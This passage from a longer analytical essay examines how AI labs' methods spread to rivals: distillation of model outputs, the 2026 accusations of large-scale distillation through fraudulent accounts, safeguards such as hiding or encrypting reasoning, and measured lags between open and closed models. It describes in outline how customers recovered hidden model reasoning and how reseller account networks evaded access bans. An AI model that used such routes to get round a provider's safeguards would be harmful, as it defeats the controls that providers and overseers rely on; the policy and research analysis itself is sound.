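DeepSeek provided the clearest public measurements when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into several smaller Qwen models. It trained them on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, about 4 billion tokens. AIME is the school mathematics competition described earlier, MATH is an easier set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers.

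| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student, a Qwen model trained on R1's examples, came within about seven points of R1 on AIME. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model, the model scored only 47%. So for a model of that size, training on a stronger model's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning and took far less compute.

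The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but just over a third of its score on AIME. On GPQA it did little better than guessing, which would score 25%. R1's full raw reasoning was available, so these results show what distillation can do when the teacher's owner cooperates.

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that distillation could let a developer use several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. The R1 results suggest a saving of several times in pretraining computation for the same GPQA score, but at least a hundred times for the same MATH score. Because these figures differ so widely, Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini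 only about 56% of the time. These last two comparisons concern savings in data and parameters rather than computation, and Epoch AI considers the evidence weak.

It also gives several reasons why distillation may help less than the figures suggest. Small students lose abilities, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, making them worse at other tasks. The leading labs can keep their best models to themselves. And reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to set up and pay for.

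Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, agrees with that last point in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). He thinks constant distillation explains much of how open models keep up, but expects it to matter less as models learn more from their own experience.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

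| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | Approximate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, programming, computer vision | 34 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming, use of software tools | 130 billion tokens |

On these figures, DeepSeek took less text from Claude than it had used to distil R1, while MiniMax took over 30 times as much. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

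Anthropic said it traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. But other companies made similar complaints that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress.

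The companies themselves have said little in reply. In its 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek addressed an earlier suspicion about OpenAI's models, saying that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by those models, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pretraining. In September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

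The American government took up the labs' complaint. In April a White House memo described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, but AsiaOne reports that they got no concrete commitments. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

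The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates don't fit. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1. DeepSeek may have used some of these three for later versions of its models, but distilling them can't be how the original R1 matched o1.

Penalties have been slower to arrive. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is before Congress, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges its passage. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

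### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one of several Chinese responses to a shortage of computing power, along with smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

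Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, took a position between these in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She told senators in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and that distillation surely helped them. But she thought that several other factors, including the companies' own inventions, were at least as important, and that no one could tell from public information how much distillation helped.

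Toner mainly argues that distillation can replace only part of the work of developing a model. It mostly supplies training data, so a developer can shorten or skip some stages but still needs chips, a method and a capable model to train. Unlike stealing the weights, distillation does not give the developer another company's model. Toner treats algorithmic secrets, which researchers often take with them when they change jobs, as a separate matter.

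R1 illustrates her point. Answers from American models may have improved DeepSeek's base model, but they could not have supplied the training method, which worked for R1-Zero without any examples of reasoning. MiniMax, which had nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, may have relied on distillation far more.

### Hiding the reasoning and limiting access

Labs can protect their models' outputs as they protect their methods, by showing outsiders less. The most valuable output to hide is the model's written reasoning. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning can run to thousands of words that another model can learn to imitate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

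Until at least mid-2026, customers could recover hidden reasoning from several companies' models, as eight researchers showed that August. They also found that some Chinese models behaved as if their developers had trained them on that reasoning, but one of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed that "there's no proof", according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. OpenAI said in September that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, which involved 15,000 suspicious users by late July. It attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company gave no technical evidence for this.

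OpenAI fixed the weakness. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and has tightened its rules on how customers may reuse that reasoning, first for accounts opened on or after 31 August and then for every account on its newest models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Preserved thinking* that the practice it restricted has legitimate uses and that some customers will have to change their software.

Hiding a model's reasoning also protects a lab less when other labs show theirs. Since January 2025, anyone has been able to read the full reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and the licence allows training on it. Hiding the reasoning of OpenAI's models therefore protects OpenAI only to the extent that this reasoning is better than the best that others publish.

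Limits on access have similar weaknesses. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers there offer it through large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also used a weaker model, the older Opus 4.8, to answer suspected distillation requests sent to Claude Fable 5, and it tells the user when this happens. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic did not at first tell users about separate restrictions on work related to frontier model development. Anthropic soon apologised and made those visible too (WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) quotes the apology). The three American agencies have since recommended that labs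 subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which is closer to the hidden version. An ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then receive worse answers without knowing it.

The surest way to stop distillation is to delay a model's release or sell it only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos. Rivals then cannot collect the model's answers to train on, but the lab gives up sales in the meantime.

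### Have these measures slowed anyone?

For most of 2026, there was little sign that safeguards were limiting distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had linked 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February, and that the figure was more than 23 million by September. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The three agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still matched Claude Fable 5.1 within about two months.

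The best evidence of a slowdown comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters reported that Z.ai, a Chinese company, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. Constantin adds that, according to another source, the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

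The sources are unnamed, and the delay they described was only weeks so far. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai released that week in its place, and projects of that size often run late for other reasons. A new American rule on renting chips abroad, in force since 19 November, may push the release into 2027. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the safeguards and how much from losing chips.

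Moonshot's switch to other teacher models shows why one lab's precautions have a limited effect. As long as Google and Meta sell models nearly as good as Claude, Moonshot loses only the difference in quality between the best teacher and the next best. Precautions would hinder a follower much more if every leading lab adopted them at once.

### What test scores can miss

Distillation makes the capability lag a poor guide to the algorithmic lead. Suppose a follower's methods are a year behind the leader's and methods improve threefold a year, so the follower needs three times the leader's computation to train an equally good model. If distillation cuts that requirement by a factor of three, the follower can match the leader's scores with the same computation. Outsiders would measure a lag of only the few months the follower spent collecting answers and training, even though its methods were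 still a year behind. The net saving is smaller if the leader also distils its own larger models, as most labs do.

The choice of tests can also hide a gap. The 7-billion-parameter student trailed R1 by less than five points on MATH, but by more than 22 on AIME and GPQA. Lambert makes a similar complaint about indexes that average many tests, because a model can do badly on one test without its average falling much. He also thinks the leading American labs know better than the makers of public tests which abilities matter in practice.

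A small gap in scores can therefore reflect either a small or a large gap in methods. DeepSeek's published recipe shows that it had a working method for R1, even if it also trained on rivals' answers. For a company that publishes less, a better test than current scores would be how well its next model performs once the company can no longer train on those answers.

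## How often do rivals find the same method on their own?

A rival's researchers may have the same idea on their own, even if a lab fires staff who talk, hides its models' reasoning and bans suspicious customers. Historians and sociologists call this multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

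The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of such cases in 1922. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and found 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently (Kelly, *What Technology Wants*, 2010). At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, for example, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether railways and electric motors together had made the electric railway inevitable.

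The sociologist Robert Merton set out the usual explanation for multiple discoveries in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the same problem. Frontier labs fit this description well because they use similar chips, read the same papers and compete on the same tests. But Merton also warned that historians know who made a discovery and seldom know how many others tried and failed.

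### How common is it in science?

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count all the work in a field, because a list of coincidences can't show how common they are. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten to their result by the time they finished. Among protein structures, which biologists register before publication, 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer. Only about 0.02% of American patent applications led to a dispute over who had invented something first.

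In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Mark Lemley, a patent lawyer at Stanford, argues that almost every important invention came from two or more separate teams at about the same time. He reports that 90 to 98% of modern patent suits are against independent inventors rather than copiers.

Lemley and Clancy can both be right, because Lemley writes about famous inventions and litigated patents, while Clancy's rates cover ideas of all kinds. Important problems attract more people. For example, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy calculates that an idea with a 2 to 3% chance of rediscovery each year has a better than even chance of going 20 years without being rediscovered. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, that falls to 12%.

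Whether rivals find an idea on their own depends on whether they can see in advance that it will be important. Clancy thinks ideas are most likely to stay lost when their value becomes clear only in hindsight, because few people look for them. If so, a lab's safest secret would be a method that other researchers consider unpromising, at least until a product demonstrates its value.

### The scaling rule

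In March 2022 DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. As training computation grows, a developer gets the best model by increasing its parameters and its training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it should have used those operations to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The smaller model would have performed better and needed less compute to run.

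According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the rule when DeepMind published it. If so, it was discovered at least twice, but not necessarily three times, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and could have taken the idea, or the beginnings of it, with them. Buck gives no dates or source, and later in the essay lists the rule among secrets that "one company had", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement.

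Still, the account is plausible because the problem was obviously important. OpenAI had published an earlier rule in 2020 that allocated most extra computation to larger models. Every lab about to spend millions of dollars on a training run had a reason to check it.

### Results too close together to be copies

Publication dates are better evidence of independent discovery than recollections. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods for handling long texts within two days of each other. Both methods divide the earlier text into blocks and let the model attend only to the blocks most relevant to the word it is processing. Neither company could have developed and tested its method in two days, so neither copied it from the other's paper, although both drew on the same older public research.

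A more famous coincidence came at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, who sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level using a formal proof language and, on some problems, days of computation.

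Neither lab was responding to the other's announcement, but the olympiad takes place only once a year. If one lab had reached gold-medal level in January and the other in June, both would still have announced it in July. The two-day gap between the announcements is therefore weak evidence of how far apart the labs were.

The same score also does not imply the same method. Both companies mentioned reinforcement learning and more computation while answering, but neither published enough detail for outsiders to compare their methods. A week later the start-up Harmonic announced that it too had solved five problems, using proofs that a computer could check line by line. In November DeepSeek, which had known for four months that a gold-medal score was possible, published a method, with downloadable weights, that reached that level on the same problems.

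### Rediscovery after a hint

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a post-training recipe with a stage it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tülu 3*, the post announcing the release, says this stage replaces the preference model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a simple function that rewards correct answers. DeepSeek used essentially the same kind of reward on mathematics to train R1, which came out two months later.

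Nathan Lambert, one of the developers, discussed the work on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*. When the team trained a model on mathematics for far longer than was practical, the model began to stop and check its own work, as o1 did. Lambert said the team had stumbled on this behaviour; they had not trained the model on o1's hidden reasoning.

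It is unclear how independent this was. The project had begun about four months before the interview, when OpenAI had not yet released o1, and the method was closely related to two others that researchers had already published. But o1 had been out for two months by then, and Lambert did not say when the team first thought of rewarding correct answers.

The team also found the method without learning how much it could do. The long training run ruined the model's other abilities. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the method always levelled off at 87 or 88% on a test of school arithmetic. DeepSeek's early trials on small models had been just as discouraging. A lab with only these results might reasonably have used its chips for something else, but o1 was evidence that larger runs were worth paying for.

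Lambert guessed that OpenAI was doing much the same thing with far more training, and expected Google and Anthropic to have equivalents within five months. Google released one in December and Anthropic in February. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model also trained by rewarding correct final answers without grading each step. Moonshot and DeepSeek seem to have found this method independently, though both knew about o1.

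An invented example shows how much time a hint can save. Suppose a lab has 20 plausible ideas, only one of which works, and needs two weeks to test each. Testing them one at a time, it will need 10.5 trials on average, or 21 weeks. If a rival's product helps the lab narrow the list to four, the average falls to 2.5 trials, or five weeks. A lab with enough chips to test five ideas at once would also need five weeks on average, even without the hint.

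### What does rediscovery cost?

If finding or checking a method takes very large experiments, only a few companies can rediscover it. The best data on this come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett listed 36 pretraining methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Where the original paper on a method gave enough detail, he added up the computation used in all its experiments.

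The costs below assume a modern Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed and a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Method | Year | Operations | Approximate cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | $60 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | $900 |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $150,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's way of saving memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | $220,000 |
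| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $530,000 |

About half of the 36 methods needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which can be tested without a full training run. Some of these nine still needed many chips, because a method for coordinating thousands of chips is hard to test on only eight.

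Among the methods that needed substantial computation, the amount they needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, a typical method in this group would take 10^24 operations by 2028, which would cost about $1.4 million at the same prices. A frontier training run in 2025 used 10 to 100 times as many operations.

So cost alone would not stop another frontier lab from rediscovering any method on Barnett's list. It would stop many universities and small companies, but those are not the rivals a frontier lab worries about most. Even so, Barnett attributes seven of the 36 methods to academic groups, and one of these, a way of finishing training on high-quality text, took slightly more computation than the Chinchilla experiments.

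Barnett's figures include only the experiments that researchers reported, so they omit failed attempts and earlier explorations. His list also excludes post-training methods and anything that closed labs have kept secret. If the labs' best secrets came from unusually large experiments, his list would understate the resources rivals need to rediscover them.

Checking a method can also take more compute than finding it. DeepMind could find the Chinchilla rule with small models, but needed a large one to prove that it held at the scale that mattered. That final model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula. This is more than five times Barnett's figure for the Chinchilla paper, which must therefore cover only the smaller experiments.

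Publishing a method mainly saves rivals the search through ideas that don't work, and they still use compute to test the method themselves. Two methods appear twice on Barnett's list, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's own experiments. OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^22 operations in its paper on training models to fill in missing text, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 to test the published method. For multi-token prediction, DeepSeek used a bit less than half as many operations as the original paper.

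Mathematical results can take less compute to check. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found errors in one of DeepMind's estimates by recovering data from a published chart and refitting the formula, without training any models. Their corrected estimate agreed better with DeepMind's other results. They could not have done this if DeepMind had kept the work secret.

Searching for new methods seems to take most of the computation. Epoch AI reports that labs spend more on experiments than on final training runs, even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from the leaders' work. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as those two companies combined. A lab with Anthropic's budget can test many more guesses at once, so other rich labs are the rivals most likely to rediscover a leader's secret. Rediscovery may keep the leading labs close together but do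 much less for the labs behind them.

### The cases nobody sees

As with the copied methods, these examples leave out secrets that no one else ever found, so they overstate how often rivals rediscover secrets. Some cases emerge only decades later, as with public-key cryptography, which British intelligence kept secret while academics discovered it independently.

There is also an opposite bias, toward undercounting, because a lab that rediscovers a rival's secret has every reason to keep quiet about it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce that they knew the scaling rule, and without Buck's remark, only DeepMind would seem to have discovered it.

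Buck, who talks to staff at several frontier labs, thinks that relatively little was ever common knowledge across the frontier companies but not public. This may mean that labs rarely rediscover each other's secrets, or that a method soon becomes public once several labs have it. Buck could also be unaware of secrets that several labs have in common.

Wars offer a way around the problem, because historians can compare everything that two separated groups of scientists published. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Clancy reports that the subjects of the two sides' papers also drifted further apart each year until the war ended, which would be unlikely if rediscovery were nearly automatic. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet mathematicians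 had done a great deal of work on such questions.

AI labs are far less isolated than that. They hire each other's staff, use each other's products and still read the research that Chinese companies publish. But the war evidence suggests that today's rate of rediscovery depends partly on what the labs shared in the past. Lemley cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr for the similar point that when people guard knowledge closely, few can make the next invention, so simultaneous inventions become rare. If the labs keep building on private work, they may rediscover each other's methods less often.

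In the simple model of channels, a given rival rediscovers a secret at an assumed rate of 0.5 a year. That is much faster than Clancy's figure for important scientific ideas, which is a 10% chance that anyone at all, not just a given rival, will make the discovery. Labs spending billions of dollars to raise the same test scores probably rediscover ideas faster than ordinary scientists do, but no one has measured how much faster. The table shows results for different rediscovery rates, with the other channels unchanged.

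| Rediscoveries per year | Average wait with publication | Average wait without it | Added by secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 months | 7.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.5 | 3.0 months | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 2 | 2.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.2 months |

Even if rediscovery is rare, ending publication lengthens the lead by only about four months in this example, because rivals still learn the secret through job moves, leaks and study of the product. Rediscovery matters more for a method that rarely spreads in those ways, such as an efficiency gain that can't be detected in the product and that only a few discreet people understand. If a rival would take ten years on average to learn such a method through those channels alone, rediscovery at a rate of 0.5 a year would cut the average wait to 20 months. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait would be five years.

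## Has the gap between leaders and followers grown as secrecy has risen?

If secrets now take longer to reach rivals, followers should have fallen further behind since the leading labs stopped publishing their methods. Outsiders can't observe the algorithmic lead, so they track the capability lag, usually between closed and open-weight models. Most estimates for 2025 and 2026 put the lag between two and ten months, and only some of them show it growing.

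### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the gap by choosing a score on a test and counting the time between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, does this on 17 tests, with score thresholds mostly five percentage points apart. For example, the closed model o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024, and the open-weight model R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

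That lag can be dated to September, as the time open models took to match the best closed model of the day, or to January, as the time since a closed model first reached the level that an open model had just matched. The study uses the later date, because the lag is still unknown for closed models that nobody has matched. If it had dated lags by the leader's release, its figures for recent months would include only the models that rivals matched quickly, and the lag would always seem to be shrinking.

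The two views gave very different answers for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) placed K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. The backward-looking lag was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview in April. By extending the trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 estimated that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months.

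That forecast may have overestimated the delay. On a different index, Raschka's figures imply that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed Claude Fable 5 by the time Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos Preview, so Moonshot took roughly seven months from the Mythos announcement to catch up with it.

The forward view is more relevant to secrecy. If a lab discovered a method that no one could copy, *How far behind are open models?* would record no gap, because it counts one only after an open model has closed it.

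### What the measurements show

A single test soon stops separating the best models, because they all score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one index, using the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A model's expected score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73% and one 30 points above scores 95%. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Because many models were scored on overlapping sets of tests, this puts old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

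In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). At times there was no gap, as when Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for seven weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

When Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or eight points on the index. The increase is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over capability levels to averaging over days.

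Both analyses counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if its lower score could be due to noise. The first counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after 14 months, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126. The second counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of calculations on resampled data. If Epoch AI had required a higher score instead, the four-month gap would have been six months.

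*How far behind are open models?* found longer lags. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

Several groups have measured the lag in hacking ability specifically. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had earlier found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months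 in October 2026, when the best open model was the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar figure, 5.7 months, from the firm Lyptus Research.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under a strict rule) |
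| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Another general index, at release | 64 to 175 days |

Raschka's range covers the lags of five open models: Kimi K3.1 Pro (64 days), Llama 3.1 405B (71), Kimi K3 (95), DeepSeek-R1 (130) and Amazon's Ergo (175). The lags show no steady trend, and both the shortest and the longest come from the last two months of 2026.

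### Why the figures differ

Raschka's figures are low partly because they describe the day of release, when an open model is closest to the frontier. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in late July. If no other open model overtook it, it was about 195 days behind just before K3.1 Pro replaced it, and its lag over those months averaged 145 days, or nearly five months. Epoch AI's 2026 figure includes this growth between releases because it averages over every day.

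*How far behind are open models?* also counts every gap that an open model closes, including old ones. Suppose a new open model passes one level that closed models reached nine months ago and another that they reached five months ago. Raschka would record a lag of five months, while the LessWrong study would record both gaps, for an average of seven. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could count as ten months behind when it was plainly closer. The reply was that K2.5 had closed a gap of about ten months but was itself less far behind.

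The measured gap also depends on which followers are compared with the leaders. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That average is twice its first figure for open models, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The comparison leaves out Meta's Llama models, and it requires a follower to come within one point of the leader, which is a stricter test than one that allows for noise.

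The tests themselves make the largest difference, as the results for Kimi K3 show.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues' tests of long tasks | Under 6 weeks (it outscored Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from Raschka | 3.1 months |
| Epoch AI's index, from scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

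According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is especially strong at programming. It did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their own work even though K3 beat it on their tests.

Developers can train a model on tasks much like those in a public test, which probably explains most of the difference between public and private test results. If developers of open models do this more than the closed labs, public tests understate their lag. But private tests may exaggerate it. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could have helped its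 models. The true lag in general ability in 2026 is therefore probably closer to six months than three, though it varies widely between abilities.

### Lags between closed labs

The lag between open and closed models reflects differences in funding as well as secrecy, since most developers of open models have far less computation than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Lags between the closed labs are better evidence of secrecy's effect, because these labs hide their methods from one another and can all afford very large training runs.

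OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 and counts a rival as having caught up once it scored within one point of GPT-5.

| Developer | Model | Release | Lag behind GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 24 November 2025 | 3.6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus (closed) | 31 March 2026 | 7.8 months |
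| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 (open weights) | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (closed) | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 months |

Google and Anthropic took less than half as long as the others. OpenAI had withheld its methods from all five companies, so its secrecy alone cannot explain the difference, although Google and Anthropic may have learned more through job moves and gossip. Alibaba kept its model closed and Z.ai released its weights, yet they reached GPT-5's level within a week of each other. A follower's resources seem to matter much more than whether its own model is open. Meta had both money and former OpenAI staff, but it was rebuilding its research group for most of those eight months.

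xAI has also kept close to the leaders at times. Its Grok 4 drew level with OpenAI's o3 on the same index 12 weeks after o3's release. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model then about five weeks old, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) notes that this would have been hard to imagine from the company, by then part of SpaceX, a year earlier.

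Leads at the top have become much shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The top position has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These periods imperfectly measure the lag between labs, because a model also loses first place when its own maker releases a better one.

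Users only slightly prefer one leading company's answers over another's. Stanford HAI found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI close together on LMArena in March 2026. The first led the fourth by 22 points, which means people would prefer the first company's answer about 53% of the time.

### Does the lag follow secrecy?

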